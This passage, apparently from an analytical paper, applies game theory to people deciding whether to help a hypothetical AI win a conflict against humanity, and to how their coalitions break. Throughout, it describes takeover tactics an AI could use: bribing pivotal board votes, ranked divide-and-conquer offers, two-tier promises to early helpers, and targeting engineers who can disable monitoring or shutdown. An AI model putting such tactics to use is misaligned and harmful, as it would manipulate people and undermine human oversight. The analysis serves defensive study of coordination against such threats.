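| 0.65 | 1 in 1.4 million | 2.25 | 47.3 | 560,000 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 5 million | 18.5 | 13.5 | 160,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 50 million | 24.35 | 1.35 | 16,000 |

A person who thinks that the AI will probably win can't claim that her choice has no chance of mattering. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning, her effect on the other members is small compared with her gain, but her effect on everyone else is not. Budolfson's T-shirt customer can rely on years of sales figures, but nobody has a comparable record of conflicts with AI.

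A real conflict might depend much less on human helpers than an election depends on voters. If the AI would win even if everybody refused to help it, δ is zero and the excuse is sound. But a forecast that the AI will win isn't enough to show that it would win without help.

All these answers to the moral excuse multiply a small chance by a large number of people. Parfit accepts that voting isn't worthwhile in self-interested terms if changing the result is its only benefit. Gelman calls voting rational for people who care about others when the stakes are high and the race is close. The first of the two conditions in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) compares the burden of voting on one person with the benefit to society. A purely selfish defector counts only her own tiny loss, so these answers don't weaken her reasons for defecting.

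### Helpers who are hard to replace

Some people's choices would matter far more than one vote. An engineer might be able to disable a data centre's monitoring, or an official might be able to delay an order to shut the AI down. By making the AI more likely to win, such people would do themselves more than trivial harm. At p = 0.65, a selfish person in the running example does better to stay loyal if defecting would raise p by more than about 6.4 percentage points. The engineer described earlier could raise it by 30 points, from 0.65 to 0.95. If he faces the usual sanction of 40, defecting is worth 26.75 to him and loyalty is worth 35.

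This protection is weak. The AI could win him over by promising him 68 instead of 50, and an AI that could identify people like him might make offers to nobody else. The protection also disappears when the AI is far enough ahead. Once p reaches 0.75, loyalty is worth no more than the 25 a helper can expect if the AI is certain to win. Beyond that point, even somebody who could guarantee the AI's victory would gain by doing so.

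The engineer may also think that a colleague would do the job if he refused. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them, and knows that another scientist will take the post if he doesn't. Venkatesh uses it to show that Kagan's reasoning doesn't answer every excuse. George's work would have a large effect, so his excuse doesn't depend on his contribution being tiny. But if the other scientist is certain to do equivalent work, George's decision has no effect on the weapons. If the replacement is less than certain, his decision has some effect, though a smaller one than if nobody would replace him.

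For a selfish person, replaceability weakens the case for loyalty in two ways. Let r be the chance that somebody else does the engineer's job if he refuses. The AI's chance of winning without him is then 0.65 + 0.3r, so the p that he faces as a loyal person rises and his δ falls to 0.3(1 − r). By the formula, he gains by defecting if r is above 0.275, so he can gain even if a replacement is unlikely.

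The moral calculation is much less sensitive to r. Even if a replacement is 90 per cent likely, the engineer's help still raises the AI's chances by 3 percentage points. The expected harm to a million loyal people is then about 3 million, while his own gain is 18.75. The expected harm would be smaller than his gain only if he put the chance of not being replaced at less than one in a million.

How replaceable a helper is depends on what the AI lacks. If it needs ten people to rent servers and has a hundred volunteers, one refusal changes little. If it can use every server it gets, each helper adds to the total and none replaces another. People are also harder to replace when they have rare skills, when the deadline is short, or when the AI needs secrecy, since anyone who turns it down could report it. In another of Parfit's rescue cases, only four people can save the hundred miners and all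 four must take part, so any one of them can prevent the rescue. Similarly, if an AI needed four specialists and there were only four, any one of them could stop it by refusing.

When several people could do the job, each may be right that someone else would do it if they refused, and each may be relying on the others to make the same excuse. Parfit's example of the two gunmen also applies here, since the candidates could stop the AI if they all refused. Whether people actually behave worse when they share responsibility is a question for experiments.

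### If people who think alike choose alike

So far the defector has treated other people's choices as fixed. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that this is sometimes a mistake, because if a problem has a right answer, everyone who reasons well will find it. He concluded that players in a prisoner's dilemma should expect to make the same choice, and should cooperate because they do better if all cooperate than if all defect. He called this "superrationality".

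In the running example, a superrational member of the group compares the 35 that everyone gets if all stay loyal with the 25 that everyone gets if all defect. She needn't believe that everybody thinks as she does. Loyalty is better for her as long as at least about 18 per cent of the group will choose as she does and the rest will stay loyal in any case. But superrationality can't help if the AI's chance of winning is above 75 per cent from the start, because then even the selfish members do better if all defect than if all stay loyal.

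Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty acquaintances, whom he invited to play a single round against one another. He expected them to reason well, but they did not reason alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector's choices were worth $43 and each cooperator's $15, but if all twenty had cooperated, they would have had $57 each.

The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found that people sometimes think this way about voting. In a 1984 experiment, they asked students to imagine supporting one of two parties in a fictional country. Under one theory of the election, the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. Under another, uncommitted voters would decide the result. One extra vote would have had the same effect under both theories, but under the first, a supporter's decision to vote was also a sign of what similar people would do. The students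 were more willing to vote under the first theory, and they thought their party more likely to win if they voted. Quattrone and Tversky called this the "voter's illusion".

Causal decision theorists agree that it is an illusion, because they hold that a choice should depend only on what it brings about. They often imagine that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would then be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't prevent cancer. Similarly, a woman's loyalty might be good evidence that people like her are loyal too, but it doesn't make them loyal. If they are going to be loyal anyway, she still gains 2.25 by defecting. Evidential decision theorists disagree, and would count that evidence as a reason to stay loyal.

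Even on the evidential view, the correlation between people's choices may be too weak to matter. A reader of Ord's essay suggested that voting could be worthwhile because other people's decisions are correlated with one's own. Another replied that hardly anyone decides whether to vote on that basis, so someone who did would learn almost nothing about other people's choices from their own. The same doubt applies to potential defectors, who differ in how they estimate p, how far they trust the AI and how much they care about others. They are much less alike than the exact copies for which timeless decision theory recommends cooperation.

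A person can also influence others directly, and causal decision theorists accept counting that influence. Glover called such effects spirals. For example, a political party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, and so it loses more. If one defection led others to defect, the first defector's δ would include their effect on the AI's chances. In the running example, though, a selfish person's defection would have to lead to about 184,000 defections, counting her own, to make loyalty the better choice for her.

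## Theory: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

In the running example the AI starts with a 65 per cent chance of winning, and every member of the group gains by defecting whatever the others do. Against a weaker AI, the same people with the same payoffs would be playing a different game. Let p₀ be the AI's chance of winning if nobody defects. As before, p rises by 0.35 if the whole group defects, and defection pays once p is above p*, which is about 0.615. Changing only p₀ gives these results:

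| Chance that the AI wins if nobody defects (p₀) | Chance if everyone defects | Gain to the first defector | Gain to the last defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1 | 2.25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −7.5 | 15.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | −27 | −4.25 |

At 0.65 the group is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.5 it is in a stag hunt, because defecting leaves a member worse off if the others are loyal but better off if enough of them have defected. At 0.2 nobody gains by defecting, even if everybody else has defected, so there is no collective action problem.

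With these payoffs, loyalty is always the better choice for a member if p₀ is below about 0.265. The game is a stag hunt between there and 0.615, and a prisoner's dilemma only between 0.615 and 0.75. Above 0.75, joint loyalty is no longer the better outcome for members, so there is no dilemma within the group.

In general, the stag hunt covers a range equal to the amount by which the whole group can raise the AI's chances, which is 0.35 here. So the more an AI depends on human help, the more likely its potential helpers are to be in a stag hunt. If it needed no help, the range would shrink to zero, and each person would only have to compare p with p*.

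### What assurance can and can't do

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished the many-person prisoner's dilemma, which he called the "isolation paradox", from the stag hunt, which he called the "assurance problem". As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, cooperating is never the best choice in the isolation paradox, but in the assurance problem it is the best choice for a person who expects everyone else to cooperate. In the AI game, a person who was certain that everyone else was loyal would stay loyal at p₀ = 0.5 but not at 0.65.

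Another economist, Thomas Schelling, studied choices of this kind in large groups. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) opens with ice hockey players who didn't wear helmets because the others didn't, though one said that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling plots what a person gets from each option against the number of others who choose it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the curve for defecting is always higher. He then asks how large a group of cooperators must be before its members are better off than if nobody had cooperated.

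In the running example, that takes about 714,000 loyal people out of the million. With fewer, each loyal person gets less than the 25 that everyone gets when all defect. At that number, the loyal get 25 and the defectors get 33.75, so the coalition is worth having, but each member would still do better by leaving it.

A prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for sanctions or some other change to the payoffs. Raising S from 40 to a little over 46 is enough to stop the first person from defecting at p₀ = 0.65. But mass defection remains a stable outcome however severe the sanction, because if everyone defects, the AI is certain to win and no human authority will be left to punish anybody. Even with S at 100, defecting is the better choice once about 43 per cent of the group have defected. The sanction has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so members now also need assurance that enough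 of the others won't defect.

Hammond discusses the "warm glow" that some people get from cooperating, which could bring about the same change more gently. If staying loyal were worth an extra 10 to each member regardless of who won, p* would rise to about 0.77, and defecting would be the better choice only after 34 per cent had defected. He is more doubtful about relying on people's wish to preserve a good rule. In a large population each person has almost no effect on how many others follow the rule, so this wish gives a calculating person little reason to follow it.

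Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives an example in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. After every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each over the whole game, and a player who always defects against one can expect 7. Cooperation is then the best reply to cooperation, though defection is still the best reply to defection.

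A decisive conflict with an AI would happen only once, but in the period before it, people known to help the AI might lose jobs, partners and friends. The prospect of these losses would discourage helping much as later rounds discourage defection in the repeated game, though not for people who could help in secret.

### The tipping point

When the AI starts with an even chance of winning, each member of the group gets 50 if all stay loyal and 30.25 if all defect. Both outcomes are stable, because the first person to leave a loyal group would get only 42.5 and the last person to hold out in a defecting group would get only 15. People do better by staying loyal until about 33 per cent of the group has defected, and by defecting once the share passes that tipping point.

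So a loyal person doesn't need to believe that everybody else is loyal. *Co-ordinated contributions*, a chapter from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, makes this point about assurance games in general. It adds that the worst outcome can occur even when each player knows that the others also prefer cooperation, since players may still be unsure what the others will do.

The tipping point moves quickly as the AI grows stronger:

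| p₀ | Tipping point (share of defectors) | Payoff if all stay loyal | Payoff if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 70 | 37.25 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 60 | 33.75 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50 | 30.25 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 40 | 26.75 |

These figures treat everyone as identical. Schelling gives an example of what can happen when people's positions differ. Each person needs 100 watts to read by and owns a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb provides half as much useful light as one's own. If people sit in a circle, everyone has two neighbours and gets 120 watts, so all the lamps stay on. If they sit in a line, the people at the ends get only 90 watts, so they switch off their lamps. The people next to them then have too little light and switch off too, and this continues until every lamp is off.

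Loyalty can unravel in the same way. Suppose p₀ is 0.5 and members differ in how far they trust the AI. A tenth of them think it will keep its promise with probability 0.9, and they gain by defecting even if everyone else stays loyal. Their help raises p to 0.535, which is just enough for another 15 per cent, who put the probability of a kept promise at 0.7, to gain by defecting too. That raises p to nearly 0.59, and a further 10 per cent, who put that probability at 0.6, defect as well. p is then about 0.62, above the threshold for everybody else. The AI ends with an 85 per cent chance of winning, although only one member in ten would have defected if all the others had stayed loyal. p could also change without anyone helping the AI, if people treated others' defection as evidence about who was winning.

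Heal and Kunreuther show that when choices reinforce one another, a group can also be tipped from an outcome that is worse for all its members into a better one. A group that had already defected at p₀ = 0.5 would need about two-thirds of its members to return to loyalty, and some of the help it had given the AI, such as a stolen access key, might be impossible to take back.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

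A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and a player can't tell from the payoffs alone which to expect. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a hunter deserts a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. In Skyrms's version, a hunter gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and nothing for hunting the stag alone. Hunting the stag together is payoff dominant, since both hunters prefer it. But a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either can expect an average of only 2 from hunting the stag, compared with a certain 3 from hunting hare. Hunting hare is therefore risk dominant, which in a game like this means it is the better choice for a player with no idea what the other will do.

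In the AI game, loyalty is payoff dominant throughout the stag hunt range. The risk-dominant choice is the one worth more to a member who considers every share of defectors, from none to all, equally likely. At p₀ = 0.5 she expects p to average 0.675, so loyalty is worth 32.5 to her and defection about 36.4. Defection is risk dominant whenever p₀ is above about 0.44, where the tipping point is exactly half the group.

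Skyrms is pessimistic about a population moving from hare to stag. If people tend to copy whatever works best, a population of hare hunters stays as it is, because anyone who tries the stag goes hungry. Occasional random changes of strategy don't help much, since a population in which they are rare still spends almost all its time hunting hare. He is more hopeful about groups whose members can choose their partners. There, stag hunters learn to seek each other out and prosper, and the hare hunters may begin to imitate them.

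That hope does not carry over well to a conflict with an AI. Two stag hunters can succeed even if everyone around them hunts hares. But the AI's chances of winning depend on its total number of helpers, so a circle of loyal friends is no safer if the rest of the group has defected. Friends can assure one another of their own loyalty but not of strangers' loyalty, which matters most.

### When people are unsure how strong the AI is

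So far we have assumed that everyone knows p₀ exactly. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that removing this assumption can leave only one outcome. They studied two-player, two-action games in which each player sees the true payoffs with a slight error. As the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out bad strategies step by step both make the risk-dominant choice. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extend the argument to a large population.

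In the AI game, each person forms a private estimate of p₀ that is close to the truth but not perfect. Anyone whose estimate is above 0.615 defects, whatever she expects others to do. A person whose estimate is just below 0.615 would do better to defect if even a tiny share of the others defected. She expects nearly half of them to have estimates above 0.615, so she defects too. Someone with a slightly lower estimate can work this out and has the same kind of reason to defect, and so on for lower estimates.

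A similar chain of reasoning starts at the low end. Anybody whose estimate is below 0.265 stays loyal. Somebody just above that would gain by defecting only if nearly everyone else defected, but about half of the others have lower estimates than hers and will be loyal. She therefore stays loyal too, and the same argument then applies to people with slightly higher estimates.

The two chains meet at about 0.44. A person whose estimate falls exactly there can't tell whether most people's estimates are higher or lower than hers, so every share of defectors seems equally likely to her and she is indifferent between staying loyal and defecting. If the errors are very small, almost everyone stays loyal when p₀ is below 0.44 and almost everyone defects when it is above.

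This hurts the group in two ways. First, people defect over a wide range of p₀ in which they would all have preferred joint loyalty. At p₀ = 0.45, each of them gets 32 but would have got 55 if everyone had stayed loyal. Second, a small gain in the AI's own strength can have a large effect. If p₀ rises from 0.43 to 0.45, the group switches from loyalty to defection, and the AI's chance of winning jumps from 43 to 80 per cent.

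Few people would reason through dozens of steps like this. Morris and Shin point out that they don't have to, because a much cruder method leads to the same choice. They can estimate the AI's strength, assume that the share of others who defect is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and do whatever is best on average. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way.

The result requires that the incentive to defect grow, or at least not shrink, as others defect. People must also think it possible that the AI is so strong that defecting is best whatever others do, and possible that it is so weak that defecting is never best. The result is less definite when people have more than two options, such as helping the AI, refusing to help it or actively fighting it. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner,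 proves that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which outcome it is may depend on how the errors are distributed.

Public news also has a stronger effect than private news. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets, which seem to overreact when a central bank announces something obvious. Traders may be behaving sensibly, because they also learn from the announcement what all the others have just heard. If an AI publicly disabled a power grid, people would revise their estimates of its strength and also expect everyone else to be thinking about defecting. For the same reason, a public failure by the AI would make people more likely to stay loyal.

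A stag hunt calls for assurance, then, but talk provides it poorly. Morris and Shin describe a two-player game in which each player benefits from the other's cooperation, whether or not they plan to cooperate themselves. Each therefore has a reason to encourage the other to cooperate, so honest talk can't secure the best outcome, though it may help somewhat. The same is true of the AI game with the usual payoffs, because even a defector does better if humanity wins and so wants everybody else to stay loyal. She can declare loyalty without giving anything up, so her declaration proves little. People would need evidence that a secret defector couldn't easily fake, or binding promises.

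### Chicken

Defection can become less attractive as it spreads. Suppose an AI with an even chance of winning offers its helpers equal shares of a fixed pool of 10 million, and again keeps its word half the time. The first helper could expect a fortune. If the whole million joined, each could expect only 5 from the pool after an AI victory, and a lone holdout would do slightly better, with 15 against their 13.25. The group settles where about 16 per cent have defected. Loyal people and defectors then both get about 44.6, less than the 50 everyone would have had if nobody had taken the offer.

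This is a game of chicken, because each person wants to defect if few others do and to stay loyal if many do. An AI in control of the world's resources might not need to ration comfort, but it could still ration positions of influence or recruit only a few helpers.

Chicken arises more naturally among people deciding whether to fight the AI. Suppose that ten loyal engineers can each shut down a data centre, and that one shutdown would cut the AI's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.35, while a second would not reduce it further. A human victory is worth 100 to each engineer, an AI victory is worth nothing, and acting lowers an engineer's own payoff by 20. An engineer therefore gains 10 by acting if no colleague does, but loses 20 by acting if a colleague also acts, so each would prefer that somebody else do it.

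If the ten engineers can't communicate and all reason alike, each acts with a probability of 4.4 per cent, and there is a 64 per cent chance that nobody acts. With two engineers, that chance is 44 per cent, so adding people who could stop the AI makes it less likely that anyone does.

Deciding in advance who acts is enough here, and sanctions or reassurance would be clumsy. If everyone knows that the job belongs to the engineer on duty, she gains 10 by doing it, since she can't count on anyone else, and the others have no reason to interfere. But an AI that learned who was on duty would know whom to bribe or threaten, which is a reason to keep the rota secret from it and name a substitute.

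A remedy for one of these games can do harm in another. In a stag hunt, news that thousands of people are resisting encourages others to join them. In chicken, the same news gives people a reason to stay at home, and a study of protesters in Hong Kong found an effect of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference to a selfish person's choice. It would also be hard to know which game people were in. If the AI's chance of winning without defectors is estimated at between 40 and 90 per cent, the game could be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Sanctions are the safer choice when the game is uncertain, because heavier sanctions also raise p* in a stag hunt.

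### Park and Tegmark's model

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark 2023) applies game theory to a related conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to limit AI to uses that support human workers, and an "AI replacement movement", which opposes such limits. The second movement consists of companies and their supporters, and no AI in the model acts for itself.

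The conflict is a version of gambler's ruin, a standard problem about two gamblers who keep betting until one has lost everything. The pro-human side has m parts and its opponent has n. They fight one battle after another, and the pro-human side wins the war if it gets n victories ahead before it falls m victories behind. Dividing a movement weakens every part of it. If the opponent has s times the pro-human side's total strength, the pro-human side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + sm/n). Its chance q of winning the war, unless sm happens to equal n, is

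q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)).

A united movement wins 60 per cent of the time against an opponent that has four times its strength and is divided into ten parts. The movement wins 39 per cent of the time if it splits in two, and less than 1 per cent if it splits in four. But if the opponent is only twice as strong, the movement does slightly better in two parts (84 per cent) than in one (80 per cent). Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is the best policy once s is large enough, and they assume from then on that it is.

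Members then vote on whether to reduce the number of parts from m₀ to m₁. Each pays a one-off cost c if the movement unites, and receives a benefit b in every later period if it wins. With r as the rate at which a member discounts the future, she refuses to unite if

(b/c) × (q(m₁) − q(m₀)) / (eʳ − 1) < 1.

She refuses if the loss is greater than the present value of victory multiplied by the improvement in the odds. If s is 4, the movement could merge two parts into one, and she discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, she would accept a loss of up to about 4.2 times the yearly benefit.

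A "defeatist" is a member who greatly overestimates s. If she believed the opponent was 20 times as strong, she would think uniting raised the chance of victory by only about 0.05 percentage points, and would give up no more than 1 per cent of a single year's benefit to unite. A "complacent" member underestimates s and sees no need to unite. A "collaborationist" has a negative b because she expects to be better off if the other side wins, so she refuses to unite even when she could do so without giving anything up.

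The woman who wants to be on the winning side doesn't quite fit any of these types. She would much rather humanity won, so she isn't a collaborationist. With the usual payoffs, she still hopes for a human victory after she defects, and would stop hoping only if the AI had promised her more than 120. She resembles a defeatist in thinking that the AI will probably win, but Park and Tegmark's defeatist only keeps her money, and nobody in their model can take a reward for helping the other side.

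The voting rule also makes cooperation unusually easy. Any member can veto unity, so each member's vote is decisive if the rest agree, whereas a potential defector in a large group has almost no influence. Members also sacrifice nothing unless all of them agree, so nobody risks making a sacrifice that the others don't make, which is the risk that makes a stag hunt difficult.

Park and Tegmark support their predictions with history and public statements by leaders of the AI industry. They describe how packaging companies created the anti-litter group Keep America Beautiful, whose campaigns drew attention to careless individuals and away from the companies' products. They say the industry leaders' statements don't prove an intention to divide anybody. The cases illustrate the model, but Park and Tegmark chose them for that purpose, so they are weak evidence that it is true.

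### Models from 2026

Two recent papers on automation reach different conclusions about which game companies are playing. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), replacing workers is the best choice for each firm whatever its rivals do, even though firms lose customers as wages disappear. No voluntary agreement to limit layoffs would hold, so firms need a rule that somebody enforces. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), automating is worthwhile for a firm if enough others automate, and the model predicts that firms will make the risk-dominant choice. These firms might hold back if they were confident that others would. The two papers describe much the same industry, so which game applies depends heavily on details of the payoffs that are hard to observe.

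*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) comes closer to modelling a conflict with an AI that acts for itself. It treats the AI and the human authorities as two players in an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. Because humanity is a single player, nobody can change sides.

Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, offer a different explanation of why threatened people fail to unite. An attacker moves against one of two potential victims. Fighting back is worthwhile only if both fight, but the bystander can see whether the first victim resists before deciding whether to join. This removes the stag hunt's usual difficulty, that each player may hold back for fear that the other will. If the bystander knew she was next, she would join, and the first victim, expecting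 her help, would fight. But the bystander stays out because she may not be a target, so the first victim expects no help and surrenders.

Suppose that a victim loses 100 if defeated and 10 by fighting, and that two victims who fight together are still defeated 40 per cent of the time. A bystander who joins the fight then loses 50 on average, so she joins only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that she is next. Suppose also that the attacker's gain from each target could be anything from 0 to 1, that it attacks the more valuable target first, and that it expects no resistance. If the attacker loses 0.2 by attacking, the chance that the second target is worth attacking too is 67 per cent, and the bystander joins. If it loses 0.5, the chance is 33 per cent and she can stay out. Raising the attacker's losses therefore deters some attacks, but when an attack does happen, it also gives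 the bystander less reason to think she is next, and so less reason to join.

Che and colleagues write about states and political movements, and their bystanders can't join the attacker. Still, an AI might gain from the same doubt if its first seizure of property looked like a dispute with a single company or country. Early victims would then need to persuade everyone else that the others would be next, and a promise to punish defectors would not help them do that.

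## Theory: how selective offers break a coalition

In the running example, the AI promises everybody the same reward. If it could offer people different terms, or choose whom to approach first, it might recruit them for much less. Economists have studied such offers mainly in business and politics, where monopolies, corporate raiders and lobbyists can sometimes defeat a group by spending far less than its members lose.

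### Dividing customers

Suppose a monopoly has 100 customers, and a rival can compete efficiently only if it serves at least 15 of them. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) point out in *Naked Exclusion* that the monopoly can keep the rival out by getting 86 customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects that no rival will appear, so she loses nothing by signing too.

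An old objection is that the signatures would cost too much. Suppose competition would save each customer $10, while the monopoly makes only $7 from each, because people buy less at high prices. Paying 86 customers $10 each would cost $860, which is more than the monopoly's $700 profit from all 100 customers. *Naked Exclusion Reply* accepts that this normally makes exclusion unprofitable. Exclusion can still be profitable when customers expect it to succeed and can't coordinate against it, because no single customer can then stop it and each sells her signature cheaply.

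The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that the monopoly doesn't need pessimistic customers if it can approach them one at a time. Suppose it needs one more signature and two customers are left. If the first refuses, the monopoly will pay $10 to the second, since keeping the rival out protects the profits it makes on everyone who hasn't signed. The first customer can see that refusing won't bring the rival in, so he signs for a token sum. With these figures, every earlier customer can reason the same way, so the monopoly collects its 86 signatures for almost nothing.

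Segal analysed "divide and conquer" offers more generally in 2003. These offers can work even if the outsider approaches everyone at once. The outsider ranks the members of the group and offers each one just enough that she would accept if everyone ranked above her accepted and everyone below her refused. The first person accepts no matter what she expects the others to do. The second knows this, so she accepts too, and so on down the list.

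An AI could use this method in the stag hunt, in which it starts with an even chance of winning and loyalty is stable as long as about two-thirds of the group are loyal. To be sure of recruiting everyone with a single offer, it would have to satisfy a person who expects nobody else to defect. With a sanction of 40, she needs an expected reward (kR) of 40. Ranked offers are cheaper:

| Place in the ranking | AI's chance of winning if only those ahead defect | Expected reward needed | Payoff once everyone has defected |
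|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 40 | 43 |
| Middle | 0.675 | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| Last | 0.85 | 7.1 | 15 |

The expected reward averages 20.6, about half of what the single offer would need. Everyone, including the person with the best offer, ends up with less than the 50 they would have had if all had stayed loyal. The AI expects to give each member about 17.5 on average, while each member loses an average of 41 (35 from the AI's better odds and 6 from possible sanctions). If the AI had already promised everyone the usual 25, it could get the whole group to side with it by raising the offers to the first third by about 7 each on average.

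*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) gives a general reason for such losses. The outsider's profit is the total value the deals produce, minus what each person could have had by refusing. The outsider can therefore gain by making refusal less attractive, even if this reduces the total.

### When each acceptance hurts those who hold out

Customers who trusted one another might all refuse to sign, but *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) shows in a model that such coordination would not fully protect a group. One principal (the outsider) offers contracts to several agents. An agent who refuses does better the more of the others are still free, so every acceptance leaves the remaining agents worse off. The model assumes that the agents never fail to coordinate, yet they still end up with less than they would have had if all of them had stayed free.

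When the principal can't approach anyone twice, there is only one equilibrium, and it has two phases. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once, on differing terms. It then approaches the others one by one with much worse offers, close to what an agent would get if she were the only one who hadn't accepted.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Five people could help an AI, and each helper is worth 55 to it. Everyone who refuses ends up with 20 for each person who is still free, counting herself, so five holdouts get 100 each and a lone holdout gets 20. The AI can't simply pay all five 100 each, because that would cost 500 and their help is worth only 275. But it can do this:

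| Person | What happens if she refuses | What she gets by refusing | Offer she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The AI gives up and all five stay free | 100 | 100 |
| Second | The AI gives up and four stay free | 80 | 80 |
| Third | The AI recruits the last two anyway | 20 | 20 |
| Fourth | The AI recruits the last person anyway | 20 | 20 |
| Fifth | She is the only one left | 20 | 20 |

The second person has bargaining power because, if she refused, the AI would have to pay the remaining three 80, 60 and 40, a total of 180, which is more than the 165 their help is worth. The third person has none, because the AI could recruit the last two without her for 60 and 40, a total of 100, and their help is worth 110. That would leave her alone with 20, so she accepts 20. The AI pays 240 in total and makes a profit of 35, while the five people together lose 260.

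In this example, the AI has to approach the last three separately. If it offered all of them 20 at the same time, they could agree to refuse and get 60 each.

The agents do somewhat better if the principal can return to people who have refused. Genicot and Ray find many equilibria in this case, and in some of them the agents can delay the principal, though they must eventually give in. The delay can be very long if the agents are very patient, but even then their payoff stays clearly below what permanent freedom would give them.

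The central assumption fits the argument for defection well, since a loyal person's payoff in the running example falls from 35 to zero as the rest of the group defects. So although reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt where everyone gets the same offer, it may fail against an AI that can offer the first few people a lot and the others almost nothing.

### Five votes for half a penny

Some groups can stop an AI by voting against it. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows how an outsider can win such a vote at almost no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes.

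Imagine a board of five people who decide by majority whether to hand an AI control of a power grid. Each would suffer a loss worth $100 to her if the proposal passed, so all five are against it. The AI offers each of them a tenth of a cent for voting yes, plus $100 if her vote turns out to be pivotal. A member who ignores the fate of the others can work out what to do from this table:

| Other members who vote yes | Her payoff if she votes no | Her payoff if she votes yes |
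|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | $0.001 |
| Two | 0 | −$100 + $100 + $0.001 = $0.001 |
| Three or four | −$100 | −$99.999 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five vote yes. The proposal would still have passed if any one of them had voted no, so nobody was pivotal and the AI owes nobody the $100. It pays half a cent in total, and the board members lose $500.

The offers have turned the vote into a prisoner's dilemma. Talking doesn't help, as Dal Bó notes, because a promise to vote no changes none of the figures in the table. The AI doesn't need to bribe all five. If it makes the offer to four, the proposal passes by four votes to one and again nobody is pivotal.

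The scheme fails if the proposal needs all five votes, because every yes vote is then pivotal and the AI has to pay the full $500. Members who can't be bribed have a similar effect. If two of the five will vote no whatever they are offered, the AI needs all of the other three and must pay them $100 each.

Dal Bó suggests that cheap bribery of this kind could help explain why some American interest groups receive political benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spend. The ratio is weak evidence for the theory, since politicians may have granted many of those benefits for other reasons. A second briber with opposite aims would prevent the outsider from winning for free, but Dal Bó finds that the result can still hold if even a small cost keeps rivals from entering.

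### Two-tier takeover bids

Corporate raiders have put similar pressure on shareholders with two-tier bids, which offer a high price for enough shares to win control and a lower price for the rest. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each. A raider offers $105 for up to 51 per cent of them and announces that it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $80 if it gains control.

If the bid fails, a shareholder who sells gets $105 a share, and one who refuses keeps shares worth $100 each. If it succeeds, a shareholder who refuses gets $80 a share, while one who sells gets $105 for some of her shares and $80 for the others, because the raider has promised the high price for only 51 per cent. So each small shareholder does better to sell in either case. When everyone sells, they receive an average of $92.75 for shares worth $100.

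In Segal's model, a raider is "inferior" if the remaining shares lose value as its stake grows, for instance because it can loot the company or force the other shareholders out. Each person who sells to such a raider harms those who don't. An AI could copy the two-tier bid by promising high positions to a limited number of early helpers and something much worse to latecomers. Employers have done much the same by offering extra seniority to strikers who returned to work. One important difference is that shareholders can usually sue a raider that doesn't pay.

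### An AI that can choose its suppliers

An AI may not have to bribe anybody if several groups of people can supply what it needs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI. In Proposition 8, two or more identical human groups compete to supply something the AI depends on, such as computer chips. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI buys from whichever group asks for least. Any group that makes no deal gets its "disagreement payoff", which Mohseni assumes is lower than what the group had before AI.

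Suppose each of two groups was worth 100 before AI and will be worth 60 without a deal. If one group asks for 90, the other can ask for 89 and win the contract. The first can then ask for 88, and the bidding continues until both are asking for 60. The winning group then helps the AI but ends up no better off than it would have been without a deal. This happens no matter how badly the AI needs the chips.

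The groups could avoid it by forming a coalition that controlled the supply jointly. The coalition would have leverage, but only up to a limit. If the AI could produce 60 per cent as much without human help, in Mohseni's basic model an AI that doesn't care about people would give up at most 40 per cent of the resources to keep that help. As the AI learned to do without people, the limit would shrink towards zero.

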